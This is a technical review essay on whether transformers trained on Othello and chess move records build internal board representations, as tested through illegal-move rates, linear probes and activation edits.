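The championship Othello model may have done far worse than the one trained on random games because human games are poor material for learning the rules, or because 112,000 games are too few. Karvonen favoured the second explanation, so he collected 16 million chess games. Chess-GPT's legal-move rate gives this explanation some support, since it shows that a model can learn to play legally nearly all the time from enough human games. But chess is a different game, and he did not train an Othello model on more human games.

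A more direct test came from Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They used the same two Othello collections, cut them down to different sizes, and trained seven model designs on each. These are the illegal-move rates for GPT-2, trained from scratch:

| Training games | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
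| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
| Full set | 5.6% | under 0.1% |

When each was trained on 20,000 games, the model trained on championship games made fewer errors than the one trained on random games. The full championship set has around 120,000 training games after the test games are set aside, and the model trained on it did better than one trained on 2 million random games. The other six designs, when trained from scratch, also did better with championship games, with error rates of 3.6% to 5.7% on the full championship set and 7.7% to 16.3% on 2 million random games. So the championship model was weak because it had little data, and a model trained on the same number of random games would have done worse.

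Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on the kind of games it was trained on, so their results don't show that human games teach the rules more efficiently. Strong players tend to choose among a few sensible moves, and a model can often find one of these without having learned all the rules. In a random game, any legal sequence of moves can occur, including ones that lead to positions no human would reach. A fair comparison would test both models on the same positions.

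On random games, the error rate falls only from 13.6% to 10.4% as the number of games grows from 200,000 to 2 million, then drops almost to zero at 20 million. Someone who stopped at 2 million might have concluded that transformers cannot learn Othello's rules from move records.

Yuan and Søgaard also had the models produce two moves in a row. The GPT-2 model trained on all the random games then failed 5.2% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for one move, and the model trained on championship games failed 28.1% of the time. They think that one-move tests overlook the deeper decisions that a game requires. That may partly explain the championship result, but it is a strange explanation for random games, which contain no strategy to learn. If the model's first move is legal, the result is still an ordinary random game, so its second move should rarely fail either. The increase may have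 more to do with how they ran the two-move test.

### Tests on familiar games

Othello-GPT's error rate of 0.01%, the lowest in the field, has held up fairly well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran Li and colleagues' released model on 1,000 new random games. Its top choice was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94%. The resulting error rate of 0.06% is several times the original figure but still tiny.

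Garg also measured the legal rate separately for positions that follow a pass, and it was 98.67%. The record omits passes, so the model has to infer them from the position, and its error rate on these positions is more than 20 times its average. Passes are uncommon, so these errors have little effect on the overall rate.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale when all the test games resemble the training games. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) built a benchmark to measure this. They trained four kinds of neural network, including a transformer, on 10 million Lichess games. The networks learned to predict the full position after every move, rather than the moves themselves as the models above did. A position includes the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling rights, and a few counters, and a prediction counts as correct only if all of it is right.

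Walker and Lyons then tested the networks on 10,000 unseen human games and on 10,000 games of random legal moves. Random chess games tend to last longer than human ones, so they added a third set of random games cut to the lengths of the human games. On the human games, scores had largely stopped improving by about 18 million weights, and the different designs scored about the same. On the shortened random games, the designs still scored differently at the largest size, about 43 million weights.

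The rules are the same in human and random games, so a network that had fully learned how moves change the board would do no worse on random games. Walker and Lyons argue that good scores on human games can come from memorised openings, common tactics and typical arrangements of pieces. Their networks had a much easier task than Chess-GPT because they received the correct board throughout training, yet testing on human games still missed some of their failures. A model trained only to predict moves could have the same weakness.

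A legal-move rate is an average over a particular set of games, and it depends heavily on which games are in the set. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models on human, computer and random games, and all of them made illegal moves when an opponent chose its moves to provoke them.

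## Reading the board from the model's activations

The models choose legal moves in new games, which suggests that they keep track of the board. If they do, the position must be encoded somewhere in the 512 numbers of the residual stream, but those numbers are unlabeled. Researchers therefore train probes to predict the content of each square from them. The next section covers whether the models also use this information.

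### How a probe works

After Othello-GPT reads the moves f5 f6 e6 f4 e3 c5, the vector for the last token, c5, is a list x of 512 numbers after, say, four layers. A short program applies the rules to work out whether each square is empty, black or white. Researchers collect x and the right answers for many positions, then train one probe per square to predict the answer from x, keeping Othello-GPT's weights fixed.

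The simplest probe is linear:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

W is a table with a row of 512 weights for each of the three answers, so Wx is three scores, each a weighted sum of the numbers in x. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Training adjusts W to reduce the loss −ln p, the same loss used to train Othello-GPT.

Each row of W is a direction in a 512-dimensional space, and its score is high when x extends far in that direction. If a linear probe succeeds, a fact such as "e5 is empty" corresponds to a direction in the activations. Attention heads and neurons also begin by taking weighted sums of x, so they can extract in one step anything that a linear probe can.

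Li and colleagues also trained probes with two layers:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Here W₂ produces a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results into three scores. Such a probe can detect combinations of features that no single weighted sum can. But a larger probe may replay part of the game itself.

Li and colleagues trained each probe on four fifths of the data and measured its error rate on the rest. Because the most common state of a square is empty, a probe that always answered "empty" would have an error rate of 52.95%. The paper gives that figure in its text and 47% in a footnote. Counting the discs supports the higher figure, because the board holds n + 4 discs after n moves, an average of just over half of the 64 squares.

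### Probes on Othello-GPT in 2022

Li and colleagues probed three versions of the network: one trained on random games, one trained on human games, and an untrained copy with random weights. These are the error rates, in per cent, after each of the eight layers:

| Layer | Linear probe, untrained | Linear probe, human games | Linear probe, random games | Two-layer probe, untrained | Two-layer probe, human games | Two-layer probe, random games |
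|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

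The linear probes never got below 20% error and did only a few percentage points better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. On the network trained on random games, the two-layer probes reached 1.7% error after layer 7. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and the results varied by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

The results for the untrained network show that the two-layer probes were not simply replaying the games. An untrained network still passes on traces of the moves, so a probe that could compute the board from those traces should have done well there too, but the error rate stayed near 26%. Training must have put something into the activations that accounts for the rest of the improvement.

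For the network trained on random games, the error falls steadily until layer 7 and rises at layer 8. The scores for the next move are computed directly from the vector after layer 8, so that vector may not need to hold the whole board. The network trained on human games had a much higher error, 9.4% at best, and made far more illegal moves.

Li and colleagues also sorted the squares by how long they had been in their current state. Probes of moderate size did best on squares that had changed some time ago, and worse on squares that had just changed or had stayed the same for a very long time. They take this to mean that the network needs time to register a change and later starts to forget it.

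They concluded from the gap between the two kinds of probe that the network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way", but this conclusion was overturned in less than a year.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, returned to the linear probe and changed its labels from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means a disc belonging to the player to move. After f5 f6 e6 f4 e3 c5 it is Black's turn, so the black discs on e3, e4 and e6 are mine and the seven white discs are yours. After Black's next move it is White's turn, and each disc already on the board changes its label unless it flipped. A flipped disc keeps its label because its colour and the player to move have both changed.

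Nanda and colleagues used the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games, and tested the probes on 1,000 games that they had held back. The best accuracy for each method, across the layers, was:

| Method | Labels | Squares correct |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest colour for that square at that move number | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
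| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the simpler probe did better than the two-layer one. The reason is algebraic. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white.

| Disc belongs to | m | To move | s | Colour | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
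| player to move | 1 | Black | 1 | black | 1 |
| player to move | 1 | White | −1 | white | −1 |
| opponent | −1 | Black | 1 | white | −1 |
| opponent | −1 | White | −1 | black | 1 |

In every row c = m × s. The activations contain m along a direction, as the 99.6% shows, and s is easy to find too, because Black plays the odd-numbered moves unless someone has passed. But a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of m and s gives their product. Suppose am + bs + d were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black rows require a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0, so d > 0. The two white rows require a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0, so d < 0, a contradiction.

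A weighted sum could still get three of the four rows right, but training does not find that solution because it minimises the average loss. When the four rows are equally common, neither m nor s correlates with c, so the loss is lowest when both are ignored and each colour is given a probability of one half.

This roughly predicts the probes' scores. Nanda and colleagues could separate empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the attention step of the first layer. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 47.05% + 52.95%/2 of squares, or about 73.5%. Its error of 26.5% is almost exactly the error on the untrained network and close to the 25% that Nanda and colleagues measured on the trained one. A probe can do slightly better than guessing because the player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped others, and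 so tends to have more discs on the board. It is unclear why Li and colleagues got up to 79.6% accuracy from the same kind of probe.

Two-layer probes don't have this problem, since they can multiply. With m and s equal to 1 or −1,

m × s = ReLU(m + s) + ReLU(−m − s) − 1

so two hidden units per square are enough. The two-layer probes of 2022 were probably reading two linear features and multiplying them. Their scores were correct, but the nonlinearity was in the translation from the model's labels to the researchers' labels.

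The model's labels make sense in hindsight because both players follow the same rules. I can play on a square when a line of your discs runs from it to one of mine, whichever colour I have. With these labels, one set of weights can handle both players' moves.

Nanda and colleagues take this as a general warning against "projecting our preconceptions." They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's formula. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that the information is missing in the form the researchers tried.

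Their probes were less accurate towards the end of the game, and they offer two explanations without choosing between them. The model may not compute an exact board because it has easier ways to find legal moves when few squares are left, or it may have developed those easier ways because it has difficulty computing the board at that stage. Karvonen adds that the linear method gave poor results on the Othello network trained on human games, so it was unclear whether a clean internal board appears only after training on huge numbers of random games.

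### Probes for chess

That question was the starting point for Chess-GPT. A chess square can be blank or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possible states. Karvonen's linear probes have 13 rows of 512 weights for each square.

He dealt with the colour problem by training one group of 64 probes on positions at White's moves and another on positions at Black's moves. Within each group, s never changes. If it is always White's move, "white" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a linear probe can read the colour directly.

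He trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, all of them absent from Chess-GPT's training data.

| Network | Squares correct, trained | Squares correct, untrained | Layer of the accurate board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% | 6 |
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% | 12 |

Both trained networks take about three quarters of their layers to compute an accurate board. Karvonen found this odd, because the deeper network could in principle have finished the board by layer 6 and used the remaining ten layers to choose a move. Instead, it took twice as many layers and produced a slightly more accurate board.

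Accuracy over all squares can hide failures on rare pieces. There are usually no more than two queens on the board, so a probe that never answered "queen" would still be right about queens on at least 62 of the 64 squares. Karvonen therefore also reported an F1 score for each kind of piece. It combines precision P (the share of squares marked "queen" that really have one) and recall R (the share of actual queens that the probe finds):

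F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the trained networks, the scores run from 0.973 to 0.998. For the untrained ones, they are between 0.47 and 0.69 for every piece and about 0.82 for blank squares. The larger network's lowest score is 0.983, for the opponent's king. There is always exactly one such king, so the probe fails to find it in roughly one position in 60. It is surprising that this score is the lowest, since many rules depend on where the kings are.

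The result shows that a network trained on ordinary human games can also develop a representation of the board that a linear probe can read. Karvonen used the same kind of probe to estimate the players' ratings, as a later section describes.

### From squares to whole boards

With 99.6% accuracy per square, the probe would get all 64 squares right about 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴) if errors were independent. For the smaller chess network, the figure is about 56% (0.991⁶⁴).

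At 99.6% accuracy, the probe gets an average of 64 × 0.004 = 0.256 squares wrong per board. Every imperfect board has at least one wrong square, so at most 25.6% of boards can be imperfect. This limit holds even though the errors are not independent.

| Probe | Squares correct | Wrong squares per board | Perfect boards if errors are independent | Perfect boards, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, two-layer, 2022 | 98.3% | 1.09 | 33% | 0% |
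| Chess, 8 layers | 99.1% | 0.58 | 56% | 42% |
| Chess, 16 layers | 99.6% | 0.26 | 77% | 74% |
| Othello, linear, mine/yours | 99.6% | 0.26 | 77% | 74% |

The true share is probably higher than the estimate that assumes independent errors, because errors come in groups. If a chess probe puts a knight on g1 when it is on f3, two squares are wrong. In Othello, a missed line of flips can produce several wrong discs, and errors are more frequent late in the game.

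So the larger chess network may well represent some part of the board wrongly in a sizeable minority of positions, even though 99.8% of its moves are legal. Both can be true because a mistake often has no bearing on the move. Whether a bishop can legally move from f1 to b5 depends on whether e2, d3 and c4 are empty, what is on b5 and whether the king is safe, so an error about a pawn on h7 doesn't matter. Some of the apparent mistakes may also come from the probe, which is trained on a limited number of games and can misread a board that the network represents correctly.

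### How much the moves give away

A probe's score means little without a comparison. Always answering "empty" gets 47% of Othello squares right, and guessing from only the square and the move number gets about 62%. A probe on the untrained network gets about 74%, because each move begins as its own random vector, and random attention weights mix these vectors without erasing them. The probe can learn to recognize each square's vector in the mix, and so identify which squares have been played on and which are empty.

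An untrained network is still a rather arbitrary standard, because it depends on how much information a random network happens to preserve. In October 2026 Garg proposed a more explicit standard, which leaves out the transformer and gives a classifier a simple summary of the moves that ignores flipping. Garg's fullest summary is in effect the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, and it records whether anyone has played on each square, which player did, and how many moves ago.

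After the moves f5 f6 e6 f4 e3 c5, a board that shows every disc in its first colour is wrong on only two squares, d5 and f5. The discs on e4 and e5 also flipped, but an even number of times, so they are back to their first colour. Over whole games this board is much less reliable, but it still scores well.

| Input | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 62% | 62% |
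| Also the last four moves | 66% | 66% |
| Also who played on the square, and when | 80% | 81% |
| Othello-GPT's activations, linear probe | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Othello-GPT's activations, nonlinear probe | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The linear black/white probe scored lower than a classifier that never simulates a flip, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. Even the best linear result of 2022, 79.6%, only matches that classifier. To compare the other probes, Garg takes the classifier's accuracy as a floor and measures how much of the remaining distance to 100% a probe covers:

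(probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

The linear mine/yours probe recovers 92% of the board. This is the strongest evidence that the network represents the board, because the score depends on tracking which discs have been flipped.

By the same formula, the nonlinear black/white probe covers only 45%, but this seems to understate the 2022 result. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the earlier work, and says that the scores are lower bounds. Putting Li and colleagues' 98.3% into the formula gives more than 90%. Garg also points out that a different summary, one that approximated the flips with rules of thumb, would raise the floor.

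Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a learned world model requires that no equally simple function can recover the board from the record itself. Garg's test is a practical way to check this. I would like to see it applied to chess, where the last move to a square reveals more about what is on it than in Othello. A list of the latest arrival on each square, with departures removed, would be nearly the whole board, so an untrained network is a weak comparison for chess.

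### Comparing models without a board

Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes for other reasons. A probe can pick up accidental correlations, and 64 separate probes reveal little about how the network arranges the squares relative to one another. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they therefore tried a method that uses no board labels, testing whether pairs of their seven model designs (GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) had similar activations.

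The method comes from work on translation, where researchers match the word vectors of two languages. Yuan and Søgaard ran two models on the same games, took the vectors from their last layers, and looked for a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's. In the supervised version, they fitted the map to pairs of vectors for the same moves in 1,000 games. In the unsupervised version, which uses no pairs, a second network learns to identify which model a vector came from, while training adjusts the map to make that as hard as possible. A further step then refines the map.

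The score is the average cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and their targets, which is 100% when they point in the same direction. Without pairs, it ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%, the highest score in the results. In the abstract, Yuan and Søgaard claim up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which they explain as a model's ability to identify the right positions on a board without being shown one. But the score measures the similarity of two models, and its calculation doesn't involve a board.

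Two models could have similar vectors because both represent the board, but also because both count the moves, are biased toward the same squares, or make the same mistakes. The vectors come from the last layer, which the network uses to predict the next move, so similar predictions alone might produce similar vectors.

Each model in this test was trained on only 20,000 games. Bart and Mistral, the pair with the score of 97.2%, chose illegal moves 31.7% and 34.4% of the time on random games, so their high score is poor evidence that both represent the board correctly. The same two models scored only 79.1% with paired examples, which should make the task easier, so the score also depends heavily on how the map is fitted.

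I think this is weaker evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, because a probe compares the activations with the actual board. Yuan and Søgaard consider it much stronger. Their result does suggest that models with quite different designs, trained on the same records, arrange their activations in similar ways.

Some evidence also suggests that the networks learn which squares are neighbours, although the training data doesn't include this explicitly. In examples from Yuan and Søgaard's two best models, the square with the vector most similar to that of the model's top choice was next to it. Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their 64 probes and joined neighbouring squares with lines. For the trained networks, the drawing looked somewhat like the grid of an Othello board. A jumbled version of the grid also appeared for the untrained network, so part of the pattern must come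 from the positions used to train the probes.

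## Changing the board inside the model

Probes can recover the board from a model's activations, but the layers that predict the next move may rely on other information in those activations, such as rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which.

In an intervention, researchers give the model the record of a real game and, without changing the record, alter the model's activations partway through so that a probe decodes a slightly different board. If the model uses the encoded board, its moves should fit the altered board, even when they are illegal in the real game.

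After the moves f5 f6 e6 f4 e3 c5 from the earlier game, Black can legally play b6, c4, c6, g4, g5 or g6. If the disc on d5 were black instead of white, Black could also play b5, capturing c5, and d3, capturing d4. Black could no longer play c6, which was legal only because it captured d5. The other five moves would still be legal. So if researchers change d5 to black inside the model, b5 and d3 should become likely moves, c6 should become unlikely, and little else should change. Random damage to the activations would hardly ever produce that pattern.

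### Gradient descent through the probe

Li and colleagues made the first edits of this kind in 2022, using their two-layer probes on Othello-GPT. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the game up to a chosen starting layer and take the vector x for the last move.
2. Choose a target board B′ that differs from the real one on a single square.
3. Apply that layer's probe p to x and compute the loss L, which is high when the probe's reading disagrees with B′.
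4. Move x a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat: x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x, where α sets the size of the step.
5. Pass the edited vector to the next layer, edit that layer's output in the same way, and continue until the last layer, which produces the prediction.

The edit uses the same loss as probe training, but it changes x instead of the probe's weights. The transformer's weights also stay fixed.

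The edit has to be repeated because each later layer can still read the vectors of earlier moves, which encode the real game. In one case, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 to black at the fifth layer, and the sixth layer changed it back. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the model stopped reversing it.

The starting layer also matters. The early layers have not yet built a reliable board, so edits there do damage. If the edits start too late, the probe decodes the new board, but the model has too few layers left to compute its consequences. The best results came from starting at layer 4 and editing five layers, though an appendix to the paper gives layer 5 as the best start.

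Li and colleagues score an edit by taking the model's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They add the number of illegal moves in that group to the number of legal moves missing from it. In the d5 example, N is 7. If the edit had no effect, the model would still rank its six old moves highest, followed by some other square. Unless that square were b5 or d3, the group would contain two illegal moves and lack two legal ones, for a total of four errors.

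The test had 1,000 edits leading to positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 leading to positions it cannot. Editing reduced the average error from 2.68 to 0.12 for the reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the unreachable ones.

Errors come in pairs, because the group of top moves is the same size as the set of legal moves, so every illegal move in the group takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the edits gave exactly the right set of moves, and an average of 0.06 means at least 97% did.

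The unreachable positions matter most for the interpretation. No game in the training data could have led to them, so the model can't have learned which moves usually follow them. Its moves still fit these positions, as one would expect if the later layers apply the rules to whatever board they receive.

The loss includes only the probe's reading of the board, so nothing in the procedure pushes the model towards moves that are legal on the edited board. Their appearance is therefore evidence that the board affects the model's choice of move. It also makes it less likely that gradient descent, with 512 numbers to adjust, satisfied the probe through some strange change that has little to do with how the model normally works.

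The same edits can show which squares a move depends on. Li and colleagues note the probability the model gives a move, change one square at a time, and record how far the probability falls. They call the result a latent saliency map. For the model trained on random games, the squares with a large effect are almost always the ones that make the move legal. If a move captures discs along two lines, as c4 does in the example above, changing a square in one line leaves the move legal, so the map can miss both lines.

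For the model trained on human games, many other squares also have an effect. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since good players look at the whole board. That is plausible, but this model's internal board is less accurate and it makes far more illegal moves, so some of the extra influence could be noise from imprecise edits.

### Adding a single vector

The mine/yours encoding made editing much simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could now change the content of a square by adding a vector:

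x′ = x + αd

d is the probe's direction for the desired content of that square, and α is the strength of the push. To turn d5 from white to black when Black is to move, they would push along the "mine" direction for d5. To remove the disc, they would push along the "empty" direction. They make one addition at each layer they edit, whereas Li and colleagues needed several steps of gradient descent.

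| Edit to Othello-GPT | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, reachable positions | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, unreachable positions | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector addition, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector addition, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Vector addition, positions after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtracting the "just flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

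Erasing a piece is an especially severe test because the edited board contradicts the record that the model is reading. If the record contains a move to d6, no legal continuation can leave d6 empty. The average of 0.02 errors means that the model's top moves still fitted the edited board exactly in at least 99% of cases.

The last row is for a different feature. Nanda and colleagues found that the model also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. They subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, which should make the model treat the disc as if it had kept its old colour. The errors fell by about 70%, so the "flipped" feature influences the model's moves, though less cleanly than the model's encoding of the board does.

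Vector addition also works only if researchers edit enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest two reasons. Information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream and may still affect the result. The model may also repair its own computation after a disturbance, as other researchers have observed in language models. The disc on C4 changed back in the next layer, which fits the second explanation, but ordinary attention to the earlier moves would have the same effect.

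Adding a single direction per square is much less likely than gradient descent to change the model's moves through some effect unrelated to its representation of the board. The direction comes from a probe trained only on ordinary games, and researchers add it without looking at the model's moves. The two methods work about equally well, which suggests that the probe's directions are close to the ones the model uses.

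### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen applied vector arithmetic to Chess-GPT in 2024. In his example, the model is about to move White's pawn from c2 to c3. He subtracts the "my pawn on c2" direction from the residual stream and deletes the pawn from the real board, which he uses to check the model's moves. The PGN text stays the same, so the pawn is still on c2 in the game record. The model then produces five moves at a temperature of 1.0, sampling each character according to its predicted probability. If the edit works, all five moves should be legal on the board without the pawn.

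He repeated this in 5,000 positions, each time deleting a piece that the model intended to move.

| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, with edit | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, with edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Without the edit, most of the model's moves are illegal on the edited board, typically because it tries to move the piece that is no longer there. With the edit, about nine in ten are legal.

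Any change that stopped the model from moving the c2 pawn would raise the legal rate on the edited board, even if the model still treated c2 as occupied. This might explain part of the gain. Karvonen's baseline is the unedited model, so it can't rule this out. A better control would change the model's activations by the same amount in an irrelevant direction.

The edited 16-layer model makes legal moves on the edited board 92.0% of the time and on the real board only 85.4% of the time, so at least 6.6% of its moves are legal only if the piece is gone. For the 8-layer model, the figure is at least 8.6%. One such move is a queen going from d3 to c2, which is illegal while White's own pawn is on c2. An edit that only made the model less likely to move the pawn would not lead it to move other pieces onto the pawn's square.

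The edits can also affect pieces they aren't meant to change. When Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, it disappeared from the map of the probe's readings, but White's other pawns became less distinct. The direction for one pawn probably overlaps with the directions for others, so subtracting it weakens them all a little. This may account for some of the 8% to 10% of moves that remain illegal on the edited board.

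The success rate also depends on the strength of the edit. It reached about 98% when Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each position until the model made legal moves. He treats this as an upper limit because he chose the strengths by checking the outcome that the success rate measures. When he set the strength by a formula, so that the probe's score for the piece reached a fixed low value, the success rate was 1 to 2 percentage points lower than with one constant strength.

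### Which layers respond

Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer chess model:

| Layer edited | Legal moves on the edited board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

(The caption in his paper calls the best layer 4, presumably because it counts from zero.)

Editing only layer 5 works nearly as well as editing several layers. The unedited model makes legal moves on the edited board 41.0% of the time. Editing layer 1 gives a much lower rate, and editing layer 8 gives about the same rate, 42.5%. After the last layer, the model only turns its vector into scores for the next character, so a change to the board comes too late to affect the move.

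Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same pattern in Othello. They trained an 8-layer model and a series of smaller ones on random games, and edited a single layer at a time. For each test, they took a game and two possible next moves, ran the model on the game with the second move added, and changed its activations to encode the board that the first move would have produced. They then used cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games, to measure how closely the model's scores for the following move matched the scores it gives after the first move.

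The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although a linear probe classified 99.5% of squares correctly there, an accuracy as high as at any layer.

Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits became less effective at every layer late in the game. They suspect that by then the model can find legal moves from surface patterns, because few possibilities remain. However, edits by Nanda and colleagues still worked well after move 30, which complicates this explanation. The late edits may have been weak partly because of the method, since Hazineh and colleagues replaced the whole board at one layer, whereas Nanda and colleagues changed one square at several layers.

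Probes can read the board inside a one-layer Othello model, but the model doesn't use it. The model makes legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes read its board about as well as they read the first layer of a deeper model, where they get about 91% of squares right, but editing the board had no effect on the next move. A model with four layers and a single attention head, however, behaved much like the full 8-layer model.

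Garg's classifier never simulates a flip and still gets 81% with the same labels, so 91% is less impressive than it sounds. The one-layer model may have only a rough representation of the board, and it has no later layers that could use it.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, located the effective layers more precisely. They trained new 8-layer Othello models with about 25 million weights and compared three ways of editing them. The first adds the smallest vector that brings a linear probe's output to the target. The second uses gradient descent through a two-layer probe. The third, which they call an inverse map, does the reverse of a probe. They train a small network to produce the model's vector from a description of the board, then overwrite the whole vector with the network's output.

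The vector addition and the inverse map worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onwards. Gradient descent worked only if it started before layer 6. Brodjian and colleagues conclude that the early layers gather information from previous moves, the middle layers assemble the board, and the later layers compute the legal moves without using the previous moves again.

They also tested whether overwriting the vector with another plausible one would be enough. For each target board, they averaged the model's vectors from the ten most similar boards in the training data and inserted that average instead of the inverse map's output. In Othello, this never produced a successful edit.

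### The finding that the boards play no role

In 2026, by contrast, Balogh and Jelasity reported in the abstract of their study of 24 chess models that the boards they extracted had no causal role in predicting the next token in most of the models. In the body of the paper, they more cautiously describe the causal link as limited. They give four reasons, none of which involves editing the activations.

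**Attacking the probe does not work well.** In the adversarial games described in the next section, an opponent plays legal moves chosen to make the model fail. One version picks the moves that most confuse the board probe. If the model relied on the same board as the probe, these moves should confuse the model too, but this opponent often did worse than one that played random legal moves.

**Training a model to make its board easier to read does not produce better moves.** For half of the models, the probe was trained together with the transformer, so that the transformer had to make the board readable. Among the models trained on Lichess games to predict the next token, this raised the probe's accuracy on occupied squares from 91.8% to 99.99%, but the share of legal moves stayed at about 99.8%.

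**Improving the board reading and improving the next-token prediction would require changing the final vector in nearly unrelated directions.** If both tasks depended on the same information, these directions should tend to align. The average cosine distance between them was 0.966 to 1.000, where 1 means they are at right angles.

**The probe's board often shows that the model's move is illegal.** Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the illegal moves provoked by the probe-confusing opponent would have been legal on the board that the probe read. For the Lichess model trained only on the next token, 19.3% would have been. With the jointly trained probe, the figure was 2.3%. (These figures follow the definition in the paper's table. The paper's text defines the ratio the opposite way, which doesn't fit the conclusion.) In most cases, then, the final vector contained the information needed to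 reject the move, but the model chose it anyway.

Three differences from the earlier work might account for the disagreement: the layer, the training data and the scoring.

The choice of layer seems to matter most. Balogh and Jelasity trained all their probes on the last of the model's 12 layers. The editing experiments show that the board representation has little or no effect on moves that late in the model. The chess model's moves barely changed when Karvonen edited its last layer, and editing the last two layers of the Othello model had no effect, even though probes could read the board there.

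After the last layer, the model can only take weighted sums of the numbers in its vector. Whether a rook can move from a1 to a5 depends on several conditions holding at once (a2, a3 and a4 must all be empty, and the king must be safe), and a weighted sum of board features can't compute this in general. Earlier layers have to compute the legal moves, so a board left in the final vector is mostly a by-product. Even if the model used the board a few layers earlier, the direction that improves the board in the final vector could easily be at right angles to the direction that improves the move.

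This also explains why joint training made so little difference. A transformer can make the board readable to a probe on its last layer by carrying the board information through to that layer, without changing how it chooses a move. An auxiliary probe in the middle layers would better test whether a more accurate board representation leads to more legal moves.

The argument has two weaknesses. In Balogh and Jelasity's notation, the token after a complete move is the next move's starting square, which must hold one of the player's pieces. A simple sum could use that part of the board, so some alignment at the last layer would not have been surprising. Their near-zero average could also come from positive and negative values that cancel out.

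The training data explains much less. One of their six collections consists of the same 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen used, and the models trained on it show the same pattern, as do the models trained on random games. Some other differences remain. Their models read UCI instead of PGN, and their probes use fixed colours for both players, which makes a linear probe's task harder. For the models without joint training, the probes correctly identified only 56% to 93% of the occupied squares. That could weaken any attack that relies on the probe, but it can't explain the results of the jointly trained models, whose probes were nearly perfect.

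The scoring matters for the weak attack. Balogh and Jelasity count an attack as successful if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. An appendix separates the two. For the model trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token, the results were:

| Opponent | All failures | Illegal moves only |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Moves that confuse the probe | 54.1% | 13.4% |
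| Moves the model finds least likely | 51.6% | 25.6% |

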